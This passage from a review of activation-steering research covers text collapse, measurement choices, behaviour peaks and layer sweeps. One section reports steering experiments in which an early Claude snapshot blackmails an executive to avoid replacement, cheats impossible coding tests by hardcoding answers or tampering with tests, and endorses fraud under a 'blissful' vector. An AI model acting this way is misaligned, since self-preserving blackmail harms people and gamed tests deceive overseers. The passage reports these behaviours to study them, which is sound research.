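In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B a system prompt that made it dismissive, then steered it towards compassion in conversations with a simulated user in distress. Under uniform steering, the repetition of four-word sequences within a reply rose from about 0.04 to 0.18 by the ninth turn. Two other methods steered only tokens whose activations fell on the dismissive side of a threshold. They produced much less repetition and kept the replies compassionate.

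*Generation Collapse* proposes steering only the early tokens of an answer, which reduced collapse and preserved the intended effect. This makes sense if the opening words and their stored keys and values keep the behaviour going, as they seemed to when steering a single token made Llama 3 refuse. *A Comparative Analysis* instead proposes gradually reducing the strength over the answer. Either method should work for behaviours that continue on their own once started, but a model might drop a writing style that its own text doesn't reinforce.

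Braun and colleagues switched steering off for any token already further along the vector than the average positive example. This reduced the damage but also weakened the effect. With Gemma 3 4B and news articles, for example, steering shifted sentiment by 0.12 points less on a scale from −1 to 1.

### Whether distance from natural activations explains collapse

Researchers often attribute the collapse of generated text to the distance between steered and natural activations. Braun and colleagues, for instance, suggest that strong steering degrades summaries by pushing activations out of distribution. If distance alone explained the collapse, two steering additions that moved an activation equally far should do similar damage.

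Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen compared several additions to the activations of Qwen3 1.7B at layer 20. They matched the additions by how much they lengthened the activation and by the cosine between the activations before and after steering. A cosine of 0.64 corresponds to a turn of about 50°. They counted placeholder text, like the codes in the soup recipe, separately from ordinary degeneration, which covers word loops, character loops and outputs under 20 characters. Lexical diversity is the number of different words divided by the total number of words, relative to the same ratio in unsteered text.

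| Addition | Length ratio | Cosine | Placeholder text | Ordinary degeneration | Lexical diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three features subtracted | 1.50 | 0.64 | 7 of 72 | 4.2% | 0.56 |
| One feature subtracted | 1.57 | 0.64 | 1 of 90 | 4.4% | 0.65 |
| 50 random directions | 1.58 | 0.64 | 6 of 2,400 | 8.5% | 0.65 |

On the recipe prompt alone, 4 of 12 outputs contained placeholder text when the researchers subtracted the three features, compared with 2 of 400 with random directions. They conclude that the loss of coherence depends on the pattern of directions, not on the size of the addition.

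The recipe result rests on four failures in twelve outputs, all answering the same prompt, and the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from 14% to 61%. The detector also matches strings such as "Vc. 100+" that came from the three-feature outputs, so it is better at finding this kind of failure than others. Inspection by hand supports the difference between the three-feature and random-direction conditions. All seven flagged outputs in the three-feature condition were real failures, while most of the six flagged outputs from random directions were loops or ordinary abbreviations.

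But random directions caused ordinary degeneration twice as often as the three features did. So on Qwen, the comparison shows that direction changes the kind of damage, but it doesn't show that random directions do less damage overall.

Their other experiments are stronger evidence against the distance explanation. They subtracted five other sets of three features from the same model, chosen so that the total change was almost equally long. None produced placeholder text in 360 outputs, but the rate of ordinary degeneration ranged from 8% to 54% across the sets. Adding the original three features at a raw coefficient of 1,000 each made 100% of outputs degenerate, while subtracting them made 31% degenerate, even though both changes lengthened the activations by a factor of about 2.5.

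The amount of damage also differed in two other models. On practical prompts such as recipes, adding three features to Gemma 2 2B caused degeneration in 21 of 36 outputs, compared with 2 of 120 for random directions of the same length. In Llama 3.1 8B, subtracting three features caused degeneration in 5 of 24 outputs, while random directions caused it in none of 120. Adding the features to Llama produced no detected loops, but lexical diversity fell to 0.42 of its unsteered level, compared with 0.94 for random directions.

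*Generation Collapse* reaches a similar conclusion without using sparse-autoencoder features. It finds that how easily generation collapses depends on the behaviour and on whether the model is steered towards or away from it.

Pushing activations further along any one direction still makes the text worse. Subtracting the original three features from Qwen caused ordinary degeneration in 4% of outputs at a coefficient of 500, 31% at 1,000 and 51% at 1,500. How quickly the text deteriorates depends on how later layers process the direction.

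The Gemma and Llama results would be harder to explain by distance if the measure of distance accounted for how much natural activations vary in each direction. Activations vary little in most directions, so such a measure would usually place a random addition further from natural activations than a feature of the same length. A measure based on the responses of later layers might support the distance explanation better, but it would measure the damage as much as the distance.

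### How summary quality falls with strength

Braun and colleagues steered 13 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with up to 70 billion parameters as they wrote summaries, using difference-of-means vectors for topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability. For the readability vector, they also had GPT-5 mini judge 250 summaries at each strength. Faithfulness means accuracy to the source, and Distinct-2 is the share of two-word sequences that are unique, so repetition lowers it.

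| Strength (multiples of the vector) | Judged faithfulness | Judged fluency | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| −2 | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| −1 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| 0 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| +1 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| +1.5 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| +2 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| +5 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.44 |

Quality hardly changes up to a strength of 1, but fluency halves between 1 and 2. Testing only at 1 and 5 would have shown that the text collapses, but not how suddenly.

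Braun and colleagues read the summaries and saw two stages of decline. The model first invents facts that suit the vector, as in the Finnair summary, and at higher strengths it repeats words associated with the vector. The readability scores don't follow this order, since fluency has already fallen further than faithfulness at a strength of 1.5. The contradiction is smaller than it seems, because they found invented facts mainly with vectors that affect content, such as sentiment. A vector for simpler language is less likely to make the model invent facts.

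The toxicity vector damaged summaries at the lowest strength. In Llama 3.1 8B, quality dropped substantially above a strength of 1, but toxic text appeared only from about 2, often as loops of toxic words. Summaries steered for sentiment stayed close to their normal quality up to 1.5. Braun and colleagues attribute the difference to safety training, which would have to be overridden before the model wrote anything toxic. They also found that larger models withstood strong steering better, which they attribute to those models having more layers to absorb it.

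### Why different measures disagree about when text collapses

Perplexity and cross-entropy under the unsteered model measure how surprising the text is, so repetitive text can score low on both. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's experiment with three features on Qwen shows how misleading these scores can be.

| Raw coefficient for each feature | Ordinary degeneration | Cross-entropy of the text under the unsteered model |
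|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.32 |
| +500 | 0% | 1.84 |
| +1,000 | 100% | 1.33 |

Raising the steering strength from 500 to 1,000 ruins every output but improves the cross-entropy. Text with a comma after every word had only about 1.3 times the unsteered cross-entropy. A coherent change of style can score worse, because the unsteered model assigns it a lower probability.

The loop detector can miss degeneration because it only flags outputs that repeat one word six times in a row. At strength 500, the outputs reused whole phrases and lexical diversity on practical prompts had fallen to about a third of normal, but the detector found no degeneration. It placed the collapse somewhere between 500 and 1,000, although by lexical diversity the text had already collapsed at 500.

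A judge model can detect both problems, but the result depends on what it is asked to rate. If the minimum acceptable score is 0.7, the readability summaries fail on fluency at strength 1.5 and on faithfulness at strength 2. A judge that sees only the summary might rate the Finnair example as excellent, because it can't check the airline's improved reputation against the article.

Task accuracy depends on how much the model has to write. In a multiple-choice test scored by the probability of one answer letter, the model generates no text, so errors can't compound and it can't fall into a loop. The same model could pass that test and still get stuck in a loop halfway through a page of prose at the same strength. When the model has to write out a solution, stopping early can make it miss the answer while leaving perplexity almost unchanged, because the few words it wrote may be ordinary.

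## Behaviours that peak at moderate strength

As steering strength increases, a steered behaviour often rises and then falls because the model's text breaks down. In other cases, the model stays fluent but switches to a different behaviour, or only the score falls because of how the experimenter counts the behaviour. The clearest example of a switch comes from Anthropic's experiments with emotion vectors.

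### Anger, desperation and calm in a blackmail test

Sofroniew and colleagues steered an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 during a test in which it plays an AI assistant with access to a company's email. The assistant learns that a new system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge of the change is having an affair. The score is the share of runs in which the model uses the affair to threaten the executive. The researchers used the early snapshot because the final version showed so many signs of recognizing the test that it never blackmailed anyone.

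In these experiments, steering strength was a fraction of the average residual norm and ranged from −0.1 to +0.1. Unless otherwise noted, the vectors come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

| Vector | Blackmail at −0.05 | Unsteered | Blackmail at +0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desperate | 0% | 22% | 72% |
| Calm | 66% | 22% | 0% |

With the anger vector, blackmail peaked at a strength of about +0.025 and became rarer at higher strengths. At +0.1, the model wrote to the whole company about the affair, ending with "Let him BURN". It then had nothing left to threaten Kyle with. After reading the transcripts, Sofroniew and colleagues concluded that extreme anger disrupts the model's planning.

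This was a real change of behaviour. The email was readable and to the point, and the added vectors were small. Adding a perpendicular vector with a relative norm of 0.1 turns an activation by less than 6°. The same switch also occurred without steering, in a separate set of runs on variations of the prompt. In a few of these runs, the model's activations pointed away from calm, and it emailed the entire company without contacting Kyle first.

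Subtracting the calm vector at a strength of 0.1 often had this result too, and the graders didn't count it as blackmail. A score that counted every harmful use of the secret might have kept rising, so the lower blackmail rate under extreme anger doesn't necessarily mean the model is safer than under mild anger.

Reward hacking (here, cheating on a programming task) showed no such turning point. Sofroniew and colleagues gave the model seven tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. Increasing the strength of the desperate vector from −0.1 to +0.1 raised the average rate of cheating from about 5% to about 70%. The same change in the calm vector lowered it from about 65% to about 10%. On one task, which required adding up a list of numbers impossibly fast, the model cheated in 30% of unsteered runs, in every run with the desperate vector at +0.05, and in none with it at −0.05.

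The difference may come from how the two behaviours are defined. Cheating includes hardcoding the expected answers, tampering with the tests and any other way of faking success, so cruder cheating by a more desperate model still counts. Blackmail requires the model to keep a secret while threatening to reveal it, so a more extreme act can fall outside the definition.

At much higher strengths, the model can stop addressing the subject while its sentences stay fluent. In another experiment, Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to describe helping someone defraud elderly people, and added the "blissful" vector at middle layers on the words naming the activity. At a strength of 0.1 the model refused, as it did without steering. At 0.3 it called the fraud "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5 it wrote about spreading happiness and didn't mention fraud. A score for endorsing fraud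 would therefore peak at the middle strength, even though the text kept becoming more blissful as strength increased.

### Peaks caused by loss of coherence

Bas and Novak (2025) provide the broadest set of curves in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours at layer 15 of 32, using difference-of-means vectors and coefficients from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 rated each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait, for coherence and for relevance to the question.

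Trait scores generally rose at small coefficients, peaked at low-moderate values, and then declined. Coherence and relevance fell throughout and approached zero at the largest coefficients. The five categories differed in how high and how early they peaked.

| Category | Examples | Trait score as strength rises |
|---|---|---|
| Persona archetypes | Pirate, vegan advocate | Among the highest peaks, at modest coefficients |
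| Style and format cues | Capital letters, double spacing | Among the highest peaks; some keep improving with strength |
| Personality traits | Extraversion, neuroticism | Lower peak, earlier decline |
| Misalignment behaviours | Deception, sycophancy | Lower peak, earlier decline |
| Public figures | Marie Curie, Alan Turing | Worst overall, with early loss of quality |

Across all trials, coherence averaged 49.3 under steering and about 88 when a prompt told the model which role to play. Relevance averaged 44.0 under steering and around 80 under prompting. If these averages include the large coefficients, which ruined the text, they overstate how much steering at its best strength reduces coherence and relevance.

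The ranking of categories is also uncertain. In a separate comparison with prompting, steering scored 90.8 for personality traits and 67.1 for persona archetypes, which reverses their order in the sweep. Bas and Novak conclude from this that steering can amplify a disposition but can't supply the facts needed to imitate Marie Curie. That is plausible, but the strength that suits neuroticism may not suit imitating Marie Curie, and they added every vector at layer 15.

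The peak also depends on the vector's quality. For the vegan persona, vectors built from few examples peaked at lower coefficients, while vectors built from more examples kept improving at higher ones. Part of a noisy vector points in irrelevant directions, so it does more damage for the same gain. The difference in trait scores between the positive and negative examples used to build a vector didn't predict how well it worked (a correlation of −0.05 across the 50 behaviours).

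Loss of coherence can make text vague without breaking it. *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models* (2026) describes changing one neuron to make a model's replies more socially distant. Distance generally increased up to a setting of 0.4 in either direction, on the method's own scale. At 0.5, distance stopped increasing, coherence dropped, and the replies became vaguer instead of colder.

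Agents act by calling tools, so they can also fail by formatting calls badly, because a badly formatted call does nothing. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, ran Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B on 50 tasks in which it could search the web, run code, handle files or ask the user for help. The table shows the share of runs with no tool calls at each strength, given as a multiple of the vector.

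| Strength | Autonomy vector, layer 22 of 40 | Tool-use vector, layer 21 of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% | 38% |
| 2 | 30% | 58% |
| 3 | 36% | 26% |
| Above 5 | 100% | – |

The autonomy vector worked as intended at moderate strength. At strength 2, requests for help fell from 1.04 to 0.12 per run, while other tool calls rose from 0.30 to 2.10. Above strength 5, the model made no tool calls at all.

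The tool-use vector made the model use tools less often at strength 2, which Yap attributes to unstable formatting. At strength 3, the model made 4.26 tool calls per run, 88% of them web searches. An experimenter who stopped at strength 2 would have concluded that the vector suppresses tool use. But this pattern is based on very few strengths, and the share of runs without tool calls is a poor measure of coherence because more than a third of unsteered runs make none.

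Vectors for persistence and risk-taking reduced requests for help without increasing any other action. A score based only on those requests would have made them look like weaker versions of the autonomy vector.

### Peaks that the scoring creates

Experimenters have to decide what to do with unreadable answers, and the choice can reverse the direction of a curve. For example, if a vector is meant to increase refusals, the measured refusal rate may rise with strength when the experimenter excludes unreadable answers, but fall when they count as non-refusals.

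| Strength | Readable answers | Readable refusals | Refusals among all answers | Refusals among readable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 95 | 57 | 57% | 60% |
| High | 20 | 18 | 18% | 90% |

The refusal rate falls with strength if unreadable answers count as non-refusals, and rises if the experimenter discards them. Published studies use both methods. *Look Before You Steer* (2026), which steers sparse-autoencoder features related to refusal, discards answers that are under five tokens long, repeat a token more than 15 times in a row or have very high perplexity. *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* (2026) reports that the induced feeling kept increasing up to the highest strength, but at that strength only 72% of outputs for gratitude and 77% for lack of control could be parsed, and the scores cover only those outputs.

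Counting every answer avoids this selection but can exaggerate an effect. In *Your LLM, Your Style*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) steered seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models between two options, A and B, and kept unparseable answers in the total. They measured a vector's range as the share of A answers at a positive coefficient minus the share at a negative one. If a model picks A 55% of the time under positive steering and produces only nonsense under negative steering, the range is 55 percentage points, even if the vector never made the model prefer B. They found large false ranges of this kind at some early layers, so they accepted only intervals of steering strength in which fewer than 1% of answers were unparseable.

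Fitting a curve to such data can increase the error. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) compared steering in ordinary chat with steering in an agent. For a vector meant to make OLMo 2 7B refuse requests as an agent, the measured effect was 0.995 at a raw coefficient of 30 and about zero at 43. Only 23% of outputs were coherent at 30, and 1% at 43.

The effect in the agent first crossed one half at a slightly lower strength than in the chat model. Pinto fitted an S-shaped curve to these points to find the strength that gives half the full effect. The collapse dominated the fit, which put the agent's midpoint at 37.1, compared with 16.7 in chat, so the agent seemed to need more than twice the strength. Pinto excluded this curve from the main conclusions.

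The cause of some reversals isn't yet clear. *Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions* (2026) describes subtracting a vector to stop models from over-interpreting distressed users' messages. Moderate strengths reduced over-interpretation in several models, but it partly returned at higher strengths. Later layers might be compensating for the change, or the scorer might be counting damaged text as interpretation. Coherence scores at the same strengths would help distinguish these explanations.

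### Whether the shape differs between model families

*Same recipe, different curves*, a blog post by bamdad, reports that how the effect changes with strength depends on the model's architecture. The experiment steered towards formal language and measured strength as a fraction of the residual norm. In Qwen2.5 7B, formality peaked at a strength of about 0.04 to 0.055, then fell as the text degenerated. In Llama 3.1 8B, it kept rising until the text became incoherent, and the last usable strength was 0.197.

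These descriptions may fit the same curve, since in both models the effect rises until the text starts to break down. The post covers Qwen past that point, where the effect falls, but covers Llama only up to it. The models clearly differ in the strength at which their text breaks down.

The post also describes a flat curve for Mistral 7B, which looked like resistance to steering. When bamdad rebuilt the formality vector from different subsets of the data, the new vectors had an average pairwise cosine similarity of about −0.13, so the method had found noise. The Qwen and Llama vectors were much more stable, with similarities of 0.97 and 0.83. A flat curve is weak evidence that a model resists steering unless the experimenter has checked that the vector is stable across subsets of the data.

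Other studies also show that models break down at different strengths. *Model vs. User* (2026) describes steering a Qwen model and two Llama models towards particular values, such as power over universalism. Qwen's text already deteriorated in some conditions at a coefficient of 2. Llama 8B declined sharply between 3 and 4, and Llama 70B declined gradually until most of the affected conditions were severely degraded at 5. In one condition, the shift in Qwen's values peaked and then shrank because its text collapsed. The shift was 0.75 at a coefficient of 3 but only 0.36 at 5, where the coherence score had fallen to 26. The coefficients aren't scaled to the length of each model's activations, which may explain part of the difference between models.

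In Pinto's chat data, the raw coefficient that produced half of the full refusal effect was 4.8 in Llama 3.1 8B, 33 in Qwen2.5 7B and 2,320 in Gemma 3 12B. Dividing the coefficients by each model's typical activation length reduced the spread across six accepted curves from a factor of 479 to 22, or to less than 3 without Gemma.

The text also breaks down in different ways. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) steered nine models with up to 3 billion parameters by adding emotion vectors at every layer. The effects grew steadily with strength until the text collapsed. The table shows the perplexity of the steered text for five of the models, with strength as a fraction of the residual norm.

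| Model | Perplexity at 0.005 | Perplexity at 0.05 | Text at high strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 29.8 | 52.1 | Coherent |
| Gemma 2 2B, instruction-tuned | 47.5 | 41.4 | Coherent |
| Gemma 3 1B, instruction-tuned | 60.5 | 19.6 | Repetitive |
| Llama 3.2 3B, instruction-tuned | 28.7 | 1,252.9 | Incoherent |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, instruction-tuned | 40.8 | 958.8 | Incoherent, with stray Chinese |

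Jeong attributes the differences to architecture rather than size. Size alone doesn't explain them, since the smallest model stayed coherent and the largest didn't. But the experiment tested each architecture at only one size, so it can't rule out a combination of the two. It also doesn't suggest that Llama models generally tolerate steering better than Qwen models, since both became incoherent by a strength of 0.05.

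The choice of test can also change the comparison. *Steering at the Source* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B lost at most 0.5% on MMLU for all but one persona, even at strengths that made their text incoherent. In bamdad's experiment, Qwen scored zero on MMLU at a strength of 0.284, while Llama scored 0.36. Guessing on four-option questions gives 0.25, so Qwen's zero probably means that it had stopped giving answers in a readable form. The two results needn't conflict if one test required written answers and the other compared the probabilities of answer letters.

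Overall, there is fairly good evidence that models break down at different strengths, and only weak evidence that the underlying curves have different shapes.

### Why a score can fall while the concept becomes more likely

Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved, in their simplified model, that the total probability of the target concept's tokens only rises with strength. To score highly for a behaviour, an answer usually must not only contain those tokens but also be readable, address the task and, in a test like the one for blackmail, carry out a plan.

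As a simplification, suppose the score is the product

$S(\alpha) = c(\alpha)\,q(\alpha)$,

where $c$ is the chance that the answer expresses the concept and $q$ is the chance that it is good enough to count. If $c$ rises and $q$ falls, the score peaks where the proportional gain in $c$ equals the proportional loss in $q$. In this invented example, both are logistic curves of equal steepness, with midpoints at strengths 2 and 6.

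| $\alpha$ | Concept, $c$ | Quality, $q$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

If quality collapsed around a strength of 3 instead of 6, the score would peak at 2.5 and reach only 0.39. A more fragile model would therefore have an earlier and lower peak, even if the vector affected the concept in the same way. With the collapse around 6, an experimenter who stopped once quality fell below 0.9 would stop at about 3.8, just before the peak, and might report no turning point.

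Scores on factual questions can depend on how readable the answers are. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) reports that steered Llama models answered correctly 30% to 35% of the time when the answer's coherence score was near 1, and 70% to 90% of the time when it was 5. The correlation across individual answers was only about 0.3, so coherent answers were often wrong too.

Self-correction under steering requires a vector strong enough to derail the answer but weak enough for the model to recover. When McKenzie and colleagues tried ten strengths on Llama 3.3 70B, successful corrections peaked at an intermediate strength, as this account predicts. But the peak was 1.0% of about 226 answers, or roughly two, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain.

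The blackmail curve for anger needs another explanation, because the model could still write and act at +0.1. An anger vector targets anger, not blackmail, so blackmail may rise and fall as "dress" did in the wedding example, with public revenge corresponding to "bride". This is only an analogy, since the theory covers tokens and not plans, but it would explain how anger could keep increasing while blackmail declined.

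Steering can also make a behaviour more common without the steered concept appearing in the text. In the list-adding task, the desperate vector at +0.05 made the model cheat every time, yet Sofroniew and colleagues saw no clear signs of desperation in what it wrote. A judge looking for desperate language would therefore have found little effect at this strength.

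## How the effect depends on the layer of injection

Most of the strength curves so far come from a single injection layer. In a layer sweep, an experimenter repeats the measurement at many layers to find the one with the largest effect. Layers differ in the norm of their activations and in how many layers follow them, so steering at a layer can have a large or small effect for reasons unrelated to the concept. The layer with the largest effect is therefore not necessarily where the model represents the concept, although researchers often interpret it that way.

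### Sweeps with the same coefficients at every layer

In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) steered LLaVA-NeXT 7B, which answers questions about images. The model converts an image into tokens and processes them together with the text in a 32-layer language model. The researchers built a difference-of-means vector for each of 50 random pairs of classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and added each vector only at the image tokens. With a vector for pizza, the model described a photograph of hay bales on a farm as a picnic.

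Vectors of the same magnitude had less effect in deeper layers. This could be because activations are larger there, but a second experiment suggests another cause. Rajaram and colleagues found that setting the activations at all image tokens to zero in an early layer made the model's descriptions incoherent, but doing so after layer 12 did not. By then the model has probably copied what it needs from the image tokens to the text tokens, so later changes to the image tokens make little difference. Coherence is an imperfect measure here, because a model that has lost the image could still coherently describe the wrong object.

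*Look Before You Steer* measures how strongly individual sparse-autoencoder features must be steered at different layers to change a model's refusal rate. For each refusal-related feature, the paper tested coefficients up to 20 to find the smallest that raised the refusal rate by ten percentage points.

| Model | Layer | Relative depth | Features that never reached the threshold | Median coefficient for the rest |
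|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 20 of 26 | 77% | 12% | 3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 22 of 26 | 85% | 27% | 3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 24 of 26 | 92% | Text collapsed | – |
| Gemma 2 9B | 20 of 42 | 48% | 3% | 3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 36 of 42 | 86% | 46% | 5 |

The researchers couldn't measure a threshold at 92% depth because the text became incoherent over so much of the tested range, so the blank result doesn't mean that features there have no effect. They attribute the incoherence to the activation norm, which was about 188 at layer 24 and 75 at layer 22, so the same coefficient steered about 2.5 times as strongly at layer 24.

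The activation norm can't be the whole explanation, though. An added vector scaled in proportion to the activation would turn the activation by the same angle at both layers, while one of fixed length would turn the longer activation less and should have done less damage there.

In the 9B model at layer 36, a coefficient of −20 lowered refusals substantially, so the features that missed the threshold could still affect refusal. In Llama 3.1 8B, all 300 features reached the threshold at both 47% and 72% depth, with average coefficients of 6.1 and 6.7. Refusal gets harder to steer towards the end of the Gemma models, but is about equally hard to steer at the two depths tested in Llama.

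### Sweeps that adjust the strength to the layer

The same coefficient can be negligible at one layer and overwhelming at another, so Xenos and colleagues set the strength as a fraction (from 0 to 1) of each activation's norm.

In *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, Kuli (2026) also scaled strength to the norm. Kuli steered Moshi, a 32-layer speech model that listens and talks at the same time, using difference-of-means vectors from emotional and neutral recordings. Kuli reduced the strength with depth, and at the chosen setting the additions were 0.30, 0.22 and 0.07 times the median norm at layers 0, 8 and 24. Spreading the steering over these three layers worked better than concentrating it, but this doesn't show how much each layer contributed.

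Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, based the unit of strength on the concept instead. At each layer, Srivastav found a direction that separated sentences in two languages and measured the average distance between the languages along it. A strength of 1 shifts the activation by that distance. The unit is set separately for each layer, but the relative norm can still vary. The experiments covered seven models with 16 to 64 layers, but included only a few layers of the largest model. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5 2B, which has 24 layers.

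| Steering direction | Where steering worked best |
|---|---|
| English to Chinese | Layers 17–23 |
| Chinese to English | A much broader range of layers |
| English to Spanish | Layers 5–7 and 17–21 |
| Spanish to English | Layers 12–17 |

Other models had different patterns. In Llama 3.2 1B, for example, steering from English to Chinese or Spanish worked best in early to middle layers.

The result of steering between English and Chinese depends on the starting language and the model's general preference for English, as well as on where the model encodes the difference between the languages. If only that location mattered, the best layer should be the same in both directions, because they use the same axis with the sign reversed. When Srivastav steered Qwen3.5 9B from Chinese to English, 82.5% of all outputs in the sweep were in the target language without heavy repetition, compared with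 6.6% from English to Chinese.

Failure in late layers was more consistent. Strong steering caused breakdown there in all 20 full sweeps, one for each combination of model and direction, starting at a median depth of 75%. The relative norm varied between layers, so larger additions may account for some of this.

Training a steering vector sets its length as well as its direction, which avoids choosing a strength by hand and can compensate for longer activations. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate vector for each layer of Qwen2.5-Math 7B (28 layers) and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (32 layers). It used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to maths problems, and kept the rest of the model fixed. Vectors at most layers improved the average score on six maths benchmarks, and many recovered a large part of the gain from training the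 whole model. No single-layer vector did as well as vectors at all layers together.

Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, trained vectors to imitate models that had gone through reinforcement learning. They studied five models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Vectors in low and middle layers worked well, but those near the output did worse. With more training, the vectors in low layers gradually approached the performance of those in middle layers, while those in late layers stopped improving early.

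In both studies, a wide range of layers could produce most of the benefit. This suggests that some of the sharper peaks in other sweeps come from the vector or the strength used at each layer. But improving at maths is a broad change that could happen in many ways, so the range may still be narrower for a specific concept.

### Following a vector through later layers

Adding a vector at one layer causes later layers to change the activations further. A vector added at layer 10 might therefore work by producing the same change at layer 20 that a vector trained for layer 20 would make directly.

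Sinii and colleagues tested this by subtracting the unsteered activation from the steered one at every later layer. In Qwen, the shift in the layer after the injection pointed in nearly the same direction for every token, with an average cosine similarity to the mean shift of at least 0.8. The similarity then fell, though it stayed above 0.3, and rose again in the last layers. However, the shift soon became almost perpendicular to the vectors trained for the later layers, so an early vector doesn't turn into a late one as it passes through the model.

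Perpendicular shifts could still have the same effect. To check, Sinii and colleagues trained new vectors at layers 14 and 15 that had to be perpendicular to the originals, and neither worked as well. Cai and colleagues had more success with perpendicular vectors when they steered several layers at once. They trained eight sets of vectors in turn, each perpendicular to all the earlier ones at the same layer. Accuracy on a science benchmark was 67.5% with the first set and still 62.0% with the eighth. The perpendicular shifts are therefore only weak evidence that vectors at different layers rely on different mechanisms.

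By the end of the network, the shifts from different injection layers were similar again. In Qwen, the average final shifts from any two injection layers before the last had a cosine similarity of at least 0.75. They formed two clusters, one for layers 0 to 17 and one for layers 18 to 26.

The vector for the last layer had a similarity of only about 0.21 to the others. It mostly made the model begin its answer with "To". Even so, it closed more than half of the performance gap between the untrained and the fully trained model. Adding "To" to the end of the prompt, without steering, gave about three quarters of the same gain. In Llama, the last-layer vector made "Step" more likely and helped less.

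Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, asked how long the vector has to stay in the stream. Suppose an experimenter adds $\alpha v$ at one layer. At a later layer $m$, the activation is

$h_m + \alpha v + r_m$,

where $h_m$ is the unsteered activation and $r_m$ is the total change in what the layers in between added. Subtracting $\alpha v$ at layer $m$ leaves $h_m + r_m$. If those layers have already turned the vector into a lasting representation of the task, $r_m$ should be enough to keep the effect going.

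The experiment used function vectors, which are averages of the outputs of a few attention heads, taken while a model performs a task such as changing verbs from present to past tense. Each prompt contained ten examples with their answers shuffled. The examples no longer demonstrated the task, so steering had to make the model perform it.

Shih and colleagues tested fourteen vectors on four word tasks, seven in Qwen2.5 7B (28 layers) and seven in Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers). They calibrated the injection at layers 7 and 8. In every case, subtracting the vector soon after adding it removed the task-specific effect. Much of the effect survived only if they waited to subtract the vector until layers 22–24 in Qwen or 18–25 in Llama. The effect therefore depended on the vector remaining present for a third or more of the network.

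Comparison vectors of the same length that weren't built for the task also began to change the answer at blocks 9–15 in Qwen and 8–10 in Llama, so even the late survival doesn't show that the model had formed a representation of the task by then.

The attention heads that supplied the vectors were in layers 16 to 18 of Qwen and layer 13 of Llama, well after the injection layer. One possible explanation is that the vector did little until it reached the layers that normally read the output of those heads. The injection would then only need to come before those layers.

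### From the best layer to the location of a concept

Concluding from a layer sweep that a model represents a concept at a particular layer takes several premises:

1. The vector has a larger effect at this layer than a comparable vector has at any other.
2. The difference comes from what the activations at this layer encode, rather than from their length, the quality of the vector or the layers that follow.
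3. Later layers respond to the vector as they would to the model's own representation of the concept.

Only with all three does it follow that the model represents the concept at this layer, and more clearly there than elsewhere.

Steering vectors are hard to compare across layers because activation norms grow with depth, sometimes unevenly. *Selective Steering* (2026) reports that in Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, the norm grew quickly in early layers, levelled off in the middle and rose sharply near the output. With a fixed raw coefficient, this growth alone would make steering at the last layers look weak.

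Scaling the added vector to the norm of the activations removes this problem, but layers still differ in how much steering they tolerate. A relative norm of 0.3 might be too weak at one layer and ruin the text at another, so a sweep across layers at one relative strength could favour the wrong layer. A fairer test compares the layers, each at its own best strength, and measures coherence as well.

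Normalization can make even trained vectors less effective. In Qwen2.5-Math 7B, the vectors for layers 23 and 24 did worse than those for neighbouring layers. Sinii and colleagues traced the dip to the normalization at the start of layer 25, so it doesn't necessarily mean that layers 23 and 24 encode less about mathematical reasoning.

The number of layers after the injection also matters. A wedding vector added at the last layer can only raise the logits of certain words by about the same amount at every token, whether or not they suit the sentence. When the vector is added earlier, the remaining layers can use it differently in different contexts.

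Cai and colleagues found evidence that steering late layers works poorly largely because it adds the same vector to every token at the same strength. Retraining the weights of one late layer worked well, but adding a fixed vector at the same depth did not. When they let the vector's strength depend on each token's activation, results improved at all four late layers they tested. Adding the same number of parameters while keeping the strength constant didn't produce this improvement.

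Injecting a vector earlier can also weaken its effect, because more of the remaining layers can cancel it. McKenzie and colleagues suggest this is why Llama 3.3 70B corrected itself more clearly when steered at layer 33 of 80 than at layer 50. The effect can therefore peak in the middle even if all layers encode the concept equally well, because early vectors undergo more correction and late ones have fewer layers left to influence.

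Most sweeps also change the vector whenever they change the layer, because they build it from activations at the injection layer. A layer may then look weak because its vector is noisy. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, measured how well the two sets of training examples separate along the steering vector. Their discriminability index is

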